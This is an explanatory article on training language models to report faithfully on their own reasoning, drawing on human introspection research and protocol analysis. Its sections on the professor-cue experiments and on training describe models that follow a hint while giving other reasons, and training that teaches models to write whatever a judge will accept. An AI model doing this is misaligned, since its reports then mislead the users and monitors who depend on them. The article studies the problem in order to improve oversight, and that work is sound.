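# Training language models to report on themselves: when the reports become faithful and when they become plausible confabulation

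## What a self-report is and what can go wrong when it is trained

A self-report is any statement a language model makes about its own reasoning, behaviour, dispositions or internal states. For example, a chatbot might say that it recommended a drug because of the patient's age, or that it would have answered differently without a hint. People use these statements to decide how much to trust an answer. Automated monitors also check models' written reasoning for signs of unsafe behaviour, a practice Hase and Potts discuss in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026).

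Self-reports are often wrong, and several research groups now train models to give better ones. The training can make a report depend on the process that produced the behaviour, but it can also teach the model to write whatever a reader or an automated judge is likely to accept. These two outcomes may look the same in the cases a developer checks.

### How a model writes, and how training changes what it writes

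A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a three-token text is therefore a product:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

and longer texts extend the same pattern. Self-reports come out of this procedure like everything else the model writes. The words of an explanation depend on the preceding text and on the model's internal computation over that text. Whether they also depend on the particular computation that led to the answer is something one has to find out case by case.

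In its first and largest round of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting model continues documents and does not yet behave like an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, which completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then continues into unrelated scraps of web text.

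Developers train the model further in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model prompts with target responses, and training raises the probability of each token in the target. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own responses, each response gets a score, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a simple rule, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right. Where no rule exists, it often comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's comparisons between responses to give any text a single number for quality. Lambert warns that this number is at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and that training can over-optimize it.

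Fine-tuning a model on self-reports requires someone to supply the reports it should have given, while reinforcement learning requires someone to score the reports it does give. Both tasks require some knowledge of what a correct report would be, and that knowledge isn't readily available for most of a large model's behaviour.

### Reports before the answer, after it and apart from it

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought counts as a self-report insofar as readers treat it as an account of how the model reached its answer. It can also help produce that answer, because later tokens depend on earlier ones.

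An explanation that the model gives afterwards has no such role, since the answer is already fixed. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, separate the two completely by placing the question and the model's answer in a fresh context and having the model write the explanation there. The model then sees only the text an outsider would see, so any advantage it has over an outsider must come from running the network that produced the answer over that text again.

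A model can also make general statements about its dispositions, such as what it tends to prefer. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices for invented characters, such as picking a washing machine for "Gregor Samsa". Hidden numerical weights on five attributes, including noise and price, determined the right choice. The weights were random, so the model could not guess them from common sense, and the training data contained only choices. The researchers then asked the model to state the weights in a separate conversation.

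The stated weights were compared with the weights implied by the model's choices, using a correlation that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Partway through training, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters already followed the hidden weights well (0.82), but its statements agreed only weakly with its choices (0.25). In a later version, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, with no training on self-reports in between. A model can thus acquire a disposition well before it can describe that disposition. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe their choices accurately.

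### Faithful, plausible and confabulated reports

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards for explanations of a model's output, and an explanation can meet either one without the other. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that produced the output.

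Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words to explain its answers. It highlights random nouns and other content words when the answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because the silly-looking highlights would warn them off the wrong answers. But the highlights would still be false as claims about which words mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

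They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. An explanation is much shorter than the process it describes and has to leave things out, so a determined critic will always find some mismatch.

Confabulation is a term from psychology and philosophy. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, applies it to people who tell a story without the relevant evidence but sincerely believe it. One of her examples is a man with brain damage who has been married for 30 years but says it has been four months. When someone asks how he could already have four children, he says they are adopted. Healthy people do something similar when they explain everyday choices whose real causes they did not notice.

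Unlike a liar, a confabulator does not know that the claim is untrue or has no basis. Confabulators also make a claim where an honestly ignorant person would say "I don't know". Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounds rather than by its falsity, because a person without access to the evidence may still be right by accident.

These distinctions can be applied to language models without deciding whether models have beliefs. A model confabulates when it gives a plausible account of itself that does not come from the process it describes, and nothing suggests that it was trying to mislead. Calling the account a lie would require evidence that the model had the right information available and wrote something else in order to deceive. A model can also express the equivalent of honest ignorance, as in "I cannot tell whether the hint affected my answer". That is a good report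 if the information is really missing, but a poor one if the model has merely learned that modest sentences score well.

A model's self-report can be right by accident. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) notes that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, only because it was trained to write that. He therefore requires a self-report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that the description would have been different if the internal state had been different. An ungrounded report may match the process today and stay the same after the process changes. He argues that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation.

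### The professor's opinion

Much of the research uses small, artificial cases in which the truth about one influence is easy to establish. One example, from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), is a multiple-choice question about which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Option A is Hohokam, and option B is Mississippian, which is correct. The prompt also includes the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." This sentence is a cue, a part of the prompt whose influence researchers can test by removing it.

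Chua and Evans show a model that answers "Mississippian" when the prompt doesn't include a professor's opinion and "Hohokam" when it does. In one response, the model first favours Mississippian in its chain of thought, then mentions the professor's choice and defers to it. In another, it connects the Hohokam with temple mounds and concludes that Hohokam is correct. The second response reads more smoothly, but it doesn't mention the professor's opinion, which changed the answer.

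A counterfactual test runs the model again on an edited prompt, in this case with only the cue deleted. If the answer returns to B, the professor's opinion caused the model to choose A. If the answer is still A, the model would have chosen it without the cue. A single rerun can mislead because models sometimes switch answers for incidental reasons. Chua and Evans put the rate of such switches at about 1 to 5%, while their cues typically changed the answers of the reasoning models they tested on 10 to 30% of questions.

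Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, reduce the noise by sampling four answers without the suggestion. They count a suggestion as influential if the model follows it and gives the same answer in at most one of the four runs without it. If the model gives that answer in three or four of those runs, they count the suggestion as not influential, and they discard cases with exactly two. They also count a suggestion as not influential if the model does not follow it.

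With the influence settled, one can look at whether the report mentions it. There are four possible combinations.

| | The report says the professor influenced the answer | The report does not say so |
|---|---|---|
| **The cue changed the answer** | Correct disclosure: the model would have chosen B and says that it followed the professor | Omission: the model gives other reasons for A |
| **The cue did not change the answer** | False attribution: the model credits the professor with an answer it would have given anyway | Correct silence: the model leaves the professor out of its reasons |

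Studies differ in what they count as reporting a cue. Chua and Evans require the text to describe the cue's effect on the answer, so repeating the professor's opinion is not enough. Cheah and colleagues, who insert single words as well as hints, look for a mention of the inserted material. The model is not at fault for following the professor in either case. Hase and Potts explicitly allow a model trained with their method to keep deferring to professors, as long as its reasoning shows when it does.

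The bottom row of the table is easy to neglect. Chua and Evans mainly examined cases in which the answer had switched, and a model that blamed the professor every time would get a perfect score on those cases alone. Zhou and colleagues found this error in practice when they gave eleven frontier models questions with a user's suggestion attached and checked whether the final answer credited it. Nine of the models disclosed an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference, so its disclosures were very weak evidence that the suggestion had mattered.

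The test detects no influence if the professor's opinion only strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway, even though the opinion may have played a part in the internal computation. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue more broadly that tests of this kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare some of a model's outputs with others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise treats every available measure as a proxy with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe the decision process directly.

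How serious the objection is depends on what the model claims. "Without the professor I would have answered B" is a claim about behaviour, and rerunning the prompt without the professor is the right way to check it. "I compared the two cultures' crops and then gave in to authority" is a claim about steps inside the model, and the same rerun cannot confirm that those steps took place.

### Why the same training can go either way

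Suppose a developer runs the counterfactual test on thousands of questions and rewards the model whenever its report agrees with the result. On our question, the model writes that it relied on the professor, and it earns the reward. The report may have come from whatever internal state moved the answer from B to A. But the model could have written the same report, and earned the same reward, by applying a rule of thumb, for instance that an answer which looks wrong and agrees with an authority was probably influenced by that authority.

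A simple rule can score well on a test of self-reports without using any knowledge of the model. Zhou and colleagues scored a rule that names the suggestion as an influence whenever the answer agrees with it. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential cases, on which blind guessing scores 0.50. The rule scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Its high scores came from wrong suggestions, which models seldom adopt unless the suggestion influenced them. For correct suggestions, which a model might well have agreed with anyway, the rule did little better than chance on two of the models.

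*Would this change your answer?* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that learn to predict their own behaviour. Such a model may use only what it learned from the training data about how it behaves, or it may also have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an equally well-informed outsider could not use. A good guess based on the training data may be enough for a user who wants to know whether an answer is independent of a hint. It is a weaker basis for oversight, because a guess that rests on typical cases is most likely to fail when the model behaves atypically.

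A developer who wants reports and not guesses first has to choose what to ask and when to ask it. Psychologists found that these choices matter greatly for people's reports of their own thinking. The developer also has to consider whether the model has the information at all. Deliberately training in a known preference or habit, as with Gregor Samsa's washing machines, gives the developer a true answer to check the report against.

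The developer also has to choose whether to reward explanations that read well or explanations that agree with the model's behaviour on edited prompts. Labels based on that behaviour can go out of date, because training may change it. Cheah and colleagues computed their labels once, from the model as it was before training, and caution that some of the improvement they measured may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels. Reports of broken rules raise a separate problem, because the reward for admitting a violation may compete with whatever the model gained from it. Finally, the developer needs a test that can't be passed by well-informed guessing.

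## What protocol analysis found about people's reports

People also explain themselves with well-informed guesses, and they often mistake those guesses for memories. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon replied that people report some things very well if they are asked soon enough about information they actually had in mind. In their method, protocol analysis, people say their thoughts aloud while they work on a task, and researchers treat the transcript, or protocol, as evidence about how they did it.

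### Explanations that an onlooker could have given

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 52 passers-by in a store looked at a row of four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it.

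In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and then did a word association task with prompts such as naming a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

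When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, roughly a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. But their reports did not match the real effect. For some answers, nobody reported an influence, and for others, up to 2.4 times as many students reported one as the pairs had probably influenced.

A third experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, compared people's reports of what had influenced their judgments with guesses by outsiders. Women read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the file said she was attractive, whether it said she was an excellent student, whether it said she had spilled coffee during the interview, whether it said she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each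 fact had influenced each rating. Other participants, the observers, never saw a file and estimated how such facts would influence their own ratings.

The experimenters averaged the answers and correlated them with the effects that the facts had really had on the ratings.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
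| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the readers and the observers knew what had influenced the readers' ratings of intelligence, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. On the other three qualities, both groups were wrong in much the same way.

Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups relied on the same shared theories about what usually causes what. With these theories, people can correctly identify a good academic record as a reason to think someone intelligent, but they miss the effect of expecting to meet someone, because few would think it makes them rate her more favourably. On this view, an accurate explanation does not prove self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson propose that researchers credit people with awareness of an influence only if their reports are more accurate than an observer's guess.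 Tests for privileged access in language models use the same standard.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in the experiments. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better at predicting the effects than their participants were at reporting them. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have made them look silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the review was selective and that participants may have responded as they thought they were expected to. It also objects to the comparison with observers, since agreement between the two groups does not show how either reached its answer.

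The errors that readers and observers shared are stronger evidence than their shared successes that the readers could not inspect their own reasons, because people who could do so should not have made the observers' mistakes. But each correlation in the table was calculated from only five pairs of averages, and an average can hide what individual readers knew about themselves. Critics who reanalysed the experiment's data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

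### What people can put into words

Ericsson and Simon thought that the argument lacked an account of how people produce a report. They gave one in 1980 and developed it in their book *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993). In their account, the information a person is attending to, which they call heeded information, is in short-term memory. Short-term memory holds only a few familiar items at once, perhaps four, and new items soon displace old ones. Some of the heeded information passes into long-term memory, and the person may be able to retrieve it later, though with gaps and mix-ups.

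People can therefore report heeded information easily while they still have it in mind, and less reliably once they have to retrieve it. They can't report what they never heeded, which includes much of their mental activity. For example, recognizing a familiar face takes a fraction of a second and leaves only the result in short-term memory, not the features that led to it. Practice has a similar effect on skills, so a beginner can sometimes describe a step that an expert cannot. Ericsson and Simon compare a well-practised skill to a compiled computer program, which runs faster than one interpreted line by line but no longer exposes its intermediate steps.

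They distinguish three levels of verbalization, according to how much work lies between the thought and the words:

- **Level 1:** The person says aloud what is already in verbal form. This should change neither the thinking nor its speed.
- **Level 2:** The person puts images or other wordless content into words, without adding anything. This may slow the work down but should not change its course.
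- **Level 3:** The person has to do something more before speaking, such as picking out thoughts of a certain kind or working out a reason. This can change the thinking itself.

Mental multiplication shows the difference. To multiply 24 by 36, most people first work out 4 × 36. They multiply 4 by 6 to get 24, keep the 4 and carry the 2, then multiply 4 by 3 to get 12 and add the 2 to get 14, which gives 144. They then add 20 × 36, or 720, to get 864. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, quote typical fragments from someone thinking aloud, such as "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". These are the intermediate results the person needed to continue, and a listener who didn't know the problem would struggle to follow them.

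Other instructions draw on other sources. The answers below are invented, apart from the first.

| Instruction | A possible answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Think aloud | "Carry the 2 … fourteen …" | Heeded information already in words (Level 1) |
| Think aloud, to someone who pictures the sum on paper | "There's 144 on the top line" | A heeded image put into words (Level 2) |
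| Give a reason for each step | "I start with the 4 because units come first" | A reason the person may have to work out on the spot (Level 3) |
| Straight afterwards: say what you remember thinking | "I got 144, then 720, and added them" | Recent memory of heeded results |
| Explain how you knew that 4 × 6 is 24 | "I just knew" | Nothing, because the retrieval left only its result |
| After fifty such problems: say how you do them | "I split one number into tens and units" | Some mixture of memory and what the person learned at school |
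| Say what you would have done with 25 × 36 | "Divided by 4 and added two zeros" | A prediction, since the event never took place |

Explaining requires a person to produce new material for a listener, while thinking aloud does not. In an experiment by Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for every move found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version. A follow-up study found the same improvement on the training puzzles when people gave their reasons silently, because looking for reasons still made them plan.

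Explaining can also make a judgment worse. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) describes an earlier study in which people tasted and rated strawberry jams. Those who only tasted and rated them agreed quite well with professional tasters. Those who first wrote down the reasons for their preferences agreed little with the professionals, but their ratings matched their written reasons. A researcher who checked only whether reasons and ratings matched would have called the reasons accurate, even though writing them had apparently changed the ratings.

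### Timing is only part of the problem

Ericsson and Simon held that retrospective reports, which people give after a task, can be accurate if they come promptly and cover information the person paid attention to. In one experiment they cite, people answered four series of 30 trials without feedback and could then describe the basis of their responses for more than 90% of the series. Their work is often summarized incorrectly as saying that concurrent reports, which people give during a task, are valid and retrospective reports are confabulated.

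Much of the evidence for thinking that people cannot report came from vague questions that researchers asked late. For example, people learn to pair word A with word C more quickly if they have already learned to pair A with B and B with C. In early studies, researchers questioned people informally at the end of the session, found no sign that anyone had used B as a link, and concluded that the link was unconscious. Later experimenters showed people each word again right after the learning and asked what came to mind, and most people reported at least one linking word. When another group practised the list for ten extra rounds, fewer people reported links, as one would expect if practice had made the links unnecessary.

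The wording of a question also affects how strong the answer is as evidence. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone solved a problem using an intermediate goal. If the researcher asks "Did you use this goal?", the person can say yes without remembering anything. If the researcher asks what goals the person used, the person has to name one, but now knows that the researcher is looking for goals. The best evidence comes from a person who mentions the goal unprompted while recounting the solution.

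Pressing people for an answer can also lead them to give inaccurate reports. In a study of children playing a wheel of fortune, one boy had correctly predicted from the patterns on display whether he would win. When the experimenters asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said, accurately, that he didn't know. They pressed him, and he gave a description that did not fit the patterns. Ericsson and Simon attribute the error to missing information.

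They apply the same reasoning to Nisbett and Wilson's evidence. The experimenters found the preference for stockings on the right by comparing many shoppers' choices, but each shopper had made only one. Other participants had to say why they had taken more electric shock than average, or how a story would have affected them without a certain passage. People can't answer such questions from memory, because the comparison was never part of their thinking. Some of the questions also contained enough background for anyone to make up a sensible answer.

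Ericsson and Simon also object that most of the questions came too late. This objection is less convincing, because Nisbett and Wilson say that in almost all the research they describe, researchers asked the questions immediately, often within seconds. If so, the errors came mainly from what the researchers asked.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon point out that their model counts these same things as heeded. Both sides hold that people can't report the operation that leads from one of these to the next, or any influence they didn't notice. But people can report a reason they heeded, as when a card player thinks "I have no hearts left, so I'll play a trump."

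Even good reports leave things out. People tend to fall silent when a task gets hard, and some thoughts pass too quickly to put into words. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". A hint may therefore have helped someone who does not mention it.

### Does reporting change the thinking?

Thinking aloud is useful as evidence only if people think much the same way when silent. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) tested this with 24 students and four tasks: adding three three-digit numbers, solving anagrams, choosing the better of two gambles, and completing visual patterns from an intelligence test. Each student did some tasks silently and, on others, reported their thinking during or after each problem.

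Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points, lowered it on the additions by 14, and made no significant difference on the other two tasks. It also slowed people down by 44% on the anagrams and 22% on the gambles. The delays of 7% on the other two tasks were statistically uncertain.

People added less accurately when thinking aloud, which fits the theory, because saying numbers aloud competes with keeping other numbers in mind. For the gambles, the theory predicted no change in accuracy, because the numbers were easy to say and the instructions asked only for thoughts, but accuracy improved. Russo and colleagues suggest that people may have taken more trouble over the multiplication because they knew others would hear their reasoning. Thinking aloud had no significant effect on performance with the visual patterns, which had seemed at risk because people had to translate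 the patterns into words. Each accuracy figure came from only six students, but the results still give good reason to have a comparison group do the task in silence, as Russo and colleagues recommend.

Schooler and colleagues studied insight problems, in which people get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. In one of their examples, a man dies in a car accident, and the doctor who sees his injured son says "This child is my son!" The doctor is the boy's mother. In their second experiment, some students stopped after two minutes to write down how they had been trying to solve the problem, others stopped to do a crossword, and the rest kept working. The students who wrote about their strategies solved 37.3% of the problems, compared with 47.5% for the crossword group and 51.2% for those who worked without a break.

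Asking for strategies is a Level 3 instruction, so this result doesn't contradict the theory. Schooler and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with standard think-aloud instructions, which told students to say whatever crossed their minds. In one experiment, thinking aloud reduced success on insight problems by 35 percentage points and on ordinary logic problems of similar difficulty by less than 2. Schooler and colleagues believe that insight depends on memory searches that people can't put into words, and that talking draws attention away from those searches.

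Ericsson (2002) defends the theory by contrasting the free expression of thoughts with the procedures that produce such effects. That defence works better for the experiments on written strategies than for those on thinking aloud. But the results do not show that the students' reports were false. Talking may have made their thinking worse, and they may still have described it accurately.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive*, combined the available comparisons between people who reported their thinking and people who worked in silence. On average, thinking aloud left accuracy unchanged, while instructions to describe or explain improved it. This supports the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining. Thinking aloud could still reduce accuracy on a particular task, because a gain on one task and a loss on another can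 cancel out in an average.

### What gets lost or added afterwards

Russo and colleagues also compared reports given during the task with reports given just after it. People who reported afterwards with only their own answer in front of them said much less than people who thought aloud. The number of statements per problem fell from 17.7 to 4.6 for the visual patterns and from 10.1 to 7.6 for the additions. This looks like forgetting, even though they reported immediately.

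When people saw the original problem again, their reports on the addition problems were longer than the think-aloud reports (13.3 statements versus 10.1). The article's text describes this as a decrease, but its counts show an increase. Russo and colleagues suspect that people fabricated statements, because anyone who can see three numbers can work out what a person adding them must have thought and report it as a memory.

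The evidence is indirect because nobody had a true record of the students' thoughts. The think-aloud reports served as the standard, but thinking aloud had itself disrupted the additions. Some of the extra statements may have been real memories that the students recalled when they saw the numbers. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that asking promptly is enough. A reminder that helps people remember also helps them reconstruct, and their words alone may not show which they did.

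*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found a similar difference in decision making. People said more while they were deciding than afterwards, and researchers learned more from the concurrent reports about the steps between seeing the options and choosing one. The retrospective reports contained more statements about the final choice. People are most likely to remember that choice and also most likely to want to justify it, and counting statements cannot show which of these explains the difference.

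### What training did to reporters

The most ambitious attempt to train people to report on their own experience took place in the early twentieth century. At Cornell University, Edward Titchener trained observers to break an experience down into elements, chiefly sensations, images and feelings, rather than name the object they were looking at. In Würzburg, Oswald Külpe and his colleagues gave practised observers short tasks, such as judging a statement or answering one word with another, and had them describe the experience straight afterwards.

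The Würzburg observers reported thoughts that came without any image or sensation. Titchener's observers looked for such thoughts and found faint images and bodily sensations. Titchener argued that the Würzburg observers had described what their thoughts were about and had overlooked the experience itself. His opponents could answer that he had trained his observers to find images. His list of mental elements did not include imageless thoughts, so an observer trained to use the list would have had trouble reporting one. There was no evidence beyond the reports to settle the matter, and behaviourists such as John Watson used disputes of this kind to argue that psychology should give up introspection.

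The model of memory may explain why more training did not help. Ericsson and Simon cite the psychologist Robert Woodworth, who reviewed the evidence in 1938 and concluded that recall, more than thought, happened without images. When people retrieve a familiar fact, they notice the result but not the steps leading to it. If the observers were trying to describe this kind of recall, both laboratories had trained them to report in detail on something they had never heeded.

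Professional training can make people's reports more accurate without giving them any better view of their own thinking. Researchers have asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they give to different test scores or financial indicators, and compared the answers with the weights implied by their judgments. The two differed considerably, but almost every study found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the agreement to rules the professionals learn in training. They propose asking stockbrokers for their weights before showing them any stocks, or asking them about a colleague's weights. If those answers predict a stockbroker's judgments as well as the stockbroker's own report after judging, the accuracy comes from knowing the profession's rules.

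Another concern is that rewarding people for what they say will make their words stop matching their actions. Verplanck and Oskamp seemed to find this in an experiment published in 1962. People stated a rule and then sorted a card into one of two piles. When the experimenters rewarded correct statements, people stated a correct or closely related rule on 92.8% of trials but placed the card correctly on only 76.8%. When the experimenters rewarded correct placement, people placed 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a correct or closely related rule on only 48.4% of trials.

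In a reanalysis that Ericsson and Simon recount, Dulany and O'Connell showed that neither gap meant much. With two piles, someone who doesn't know the rule will still guess right half the time. If people know the rule on a fraction k of the trials, they should place k + (1 − k)/2 of the cards correctly. Setting this equal to the observed 0.718 gives k = 0.436, close to the 48.4% of trials on which they stated the rule. The other gap arose because the rules were ambiguous for some cards, so people who had been told the rule misplaced just as many cards.

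Dulany and O'Connell also found that people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Rewarding the statements had not made them differ from people's actions here. But people were stating a rule they were about to use, so the experimenters could check each statement against the next move, which isn't possible when someone explains a judgment they have already made.

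None of this shows whether careful coaching could improve people's reports of their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they did not try coaching, interrupt people in the middle of a judgment, or tell them in advance to watch their thinking. Later experiments encouraged students to explain material to themselves as they studied. In one that Ericsson and Simon cite, these students remembered and understood more than a comparison group. This result does not show whether the students' explanations described how they had been thinking.

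Protocol analysis uses only a little training. Before the main task, people practise thinking aloud on simple problems such as 24 × 36. Ericsson and Simon recommend this because many people, especially students, are used to explaining their thoughts to a listener. The practice teaches them to focus on the problem and leave out the explanations.

### Conditions for a valid report

Taken together, the theory and the experiments suggest that a person's report deserves trust to the extent that it meets these conditions:

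1. The person heeded the information during the task. Fast recognition, well-practised steps and unnoticed influences do not qualify.
2. The report comes during the task or promptly after it, before other thoughts have displaced the information.
3. The question concerns what the person was thinking on that occasion. It does not ask for a general method, a hypothetical case, a comparison with other people or a cause that the person never considered.
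4. The question neither suggests an answer nor supplies enough background to construct one, and the person is free to say "I don't know".
5. The person does not have to justify or explain anything while working, and a silent comparison group shows that reporting has not changed the performance.
6. The report agrees with other evidence of what the person did, and it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the same situation.

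## Choosing what to ask a model and when to ask it

The conditions for trusting a person's report apply only partly to language models and need some adapting. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) applies protocol analysis to the reasoning that models write while solving test questions. Like the psychologists, it checks that reasoning against outside criteria instead of accepting it as a transparent record. The same caution is appropriate for any self-report by a model.

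| A person's report deserves more trust if | Nearest counterpart in a model | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The person heeded the information | The information is in the text, or in stored results that later steps can use | Nothing separates "heeded" results from everything else in storage |
| The report comes promptly | The report comes in the same context as the answer, with nothing deleted | Stored results do not fade, so delay alone costs nothing |
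| The question concerns that one occasion | The question concerns this answer to this prompt | Researchers can rerun a model, so they can also check its answers to hypothetical questions |
| The question neither suggests nor supplies an answer | The wording is neutral, and "I cannot tell" is an acceptable reply | The prompt usually stays in view, so the model has material for a reconstruction |
| Reporting leaves the task unchanged | The model gives the same answer without the report | Developers want a chain of thought to improve the answer |
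| The report fits other evidence and beats an observer's guess | The report fits reruns on edited prompts and beats a second model's guess | The second model can read exactly the same text, which a human observer rarely can |

### What a model can read when it reports

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Most of this computation handles each token separately. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes attention as the only operation that connects tokens.

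In attention, a layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query q with the key kᵢ of every token so far, and gives token i a weight proportional to

exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. It then adds up the tokens' values in proportion to these weights. The program running the model keeps the keys and values of all past tokens in storage so that it does not have to compute them again.

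A model that explains its answer in the same conversation can use both the text so far and the stored results of its computation over that text. These results are the closest thing it has to a memory of what it was doing.

Some models use stored results from before a reply when asked whether they meant it. In one of Lindsey's experiments, models read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually answered that it was an accident. But when he added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations over the original sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as its own. Adding the pattern after the reply did not have this effect. The text was identical each time, so the model's answer must have depended on the stored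 results from before the reply.

After accepting the word "bread", the model made up a reason why it had come to mind. A single self-report can therefore contain one claim that depends on the model's earlier state and another that is confabulated.

Information can also shape what a model writes without being the source of its self-reports. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models process their own and each other's answers and measured how uncertain each model was about the next token. Every model was most certain on its own text, so something in its computation distinguished that text from the rest. When asked, models could also report that someone else had written the start of their reply, but they did this through a different mechanism that operated only just before the judgment. A correct answer to "Did you write this?" may therefore come from a new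 assessment rather than from whatever had been affecting the model's behaviour all along.

In a fresh context, the model has only its weights and whatever text the developer shows it. The model's stored results depend on all the preceding text, so they change if the developer deletes the chain of thought or pastes the answer into a new prompt. If a program reloads the same conversation, even a week later, the model recomputes essentially the same results. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) points out that one model can even take over another's conversation and continue as if it had been there from the start.

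Asking in the same context gives the model more to draw on, but also lets it repeat or defend what it has already written. A fresh context prevents this if the developer leaves out the earlier reasoning. In both cases the context usually includes the original question, so the model may work out what it must have thought, as the students may have done when they saw the addition problem again.

### Is a chain of thought a concurrent report?

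A chain of thought looks like thinking aloud because the model writes it during the task, before the answer. The resemblance is closest for intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model works out that the third side is 13 cm, writes this down and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Once "13" is in the text, later steps can use it, much as someone multiplying 24 by 36 remembers that 24 times 6 is 144.

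Thinking aloud is not supposed to change how people think. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, asked 640 people to say everything that went through their minds while they tried to make 24 from four numbers. Another 60 people worked without this instruction. On the same problems, those thinking aloud succeeded 49% of the time and the others 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those thinking aloud took about seven seconds longer per problem, but largely the same problems were hard for both groups.

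A model may be able to solve a problem only with a chain of thought. The text must then contribute something to the answer, so it is part of the work as well as a report on it. This gives it an advantage over an explanation written afterwards.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can help for reasons other than what the words mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they could first produce dots or special "pause" tokens, which have no content but give the model more computation. On easy problems, the written reasoning may contribute nothing. In another example they cite, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted.

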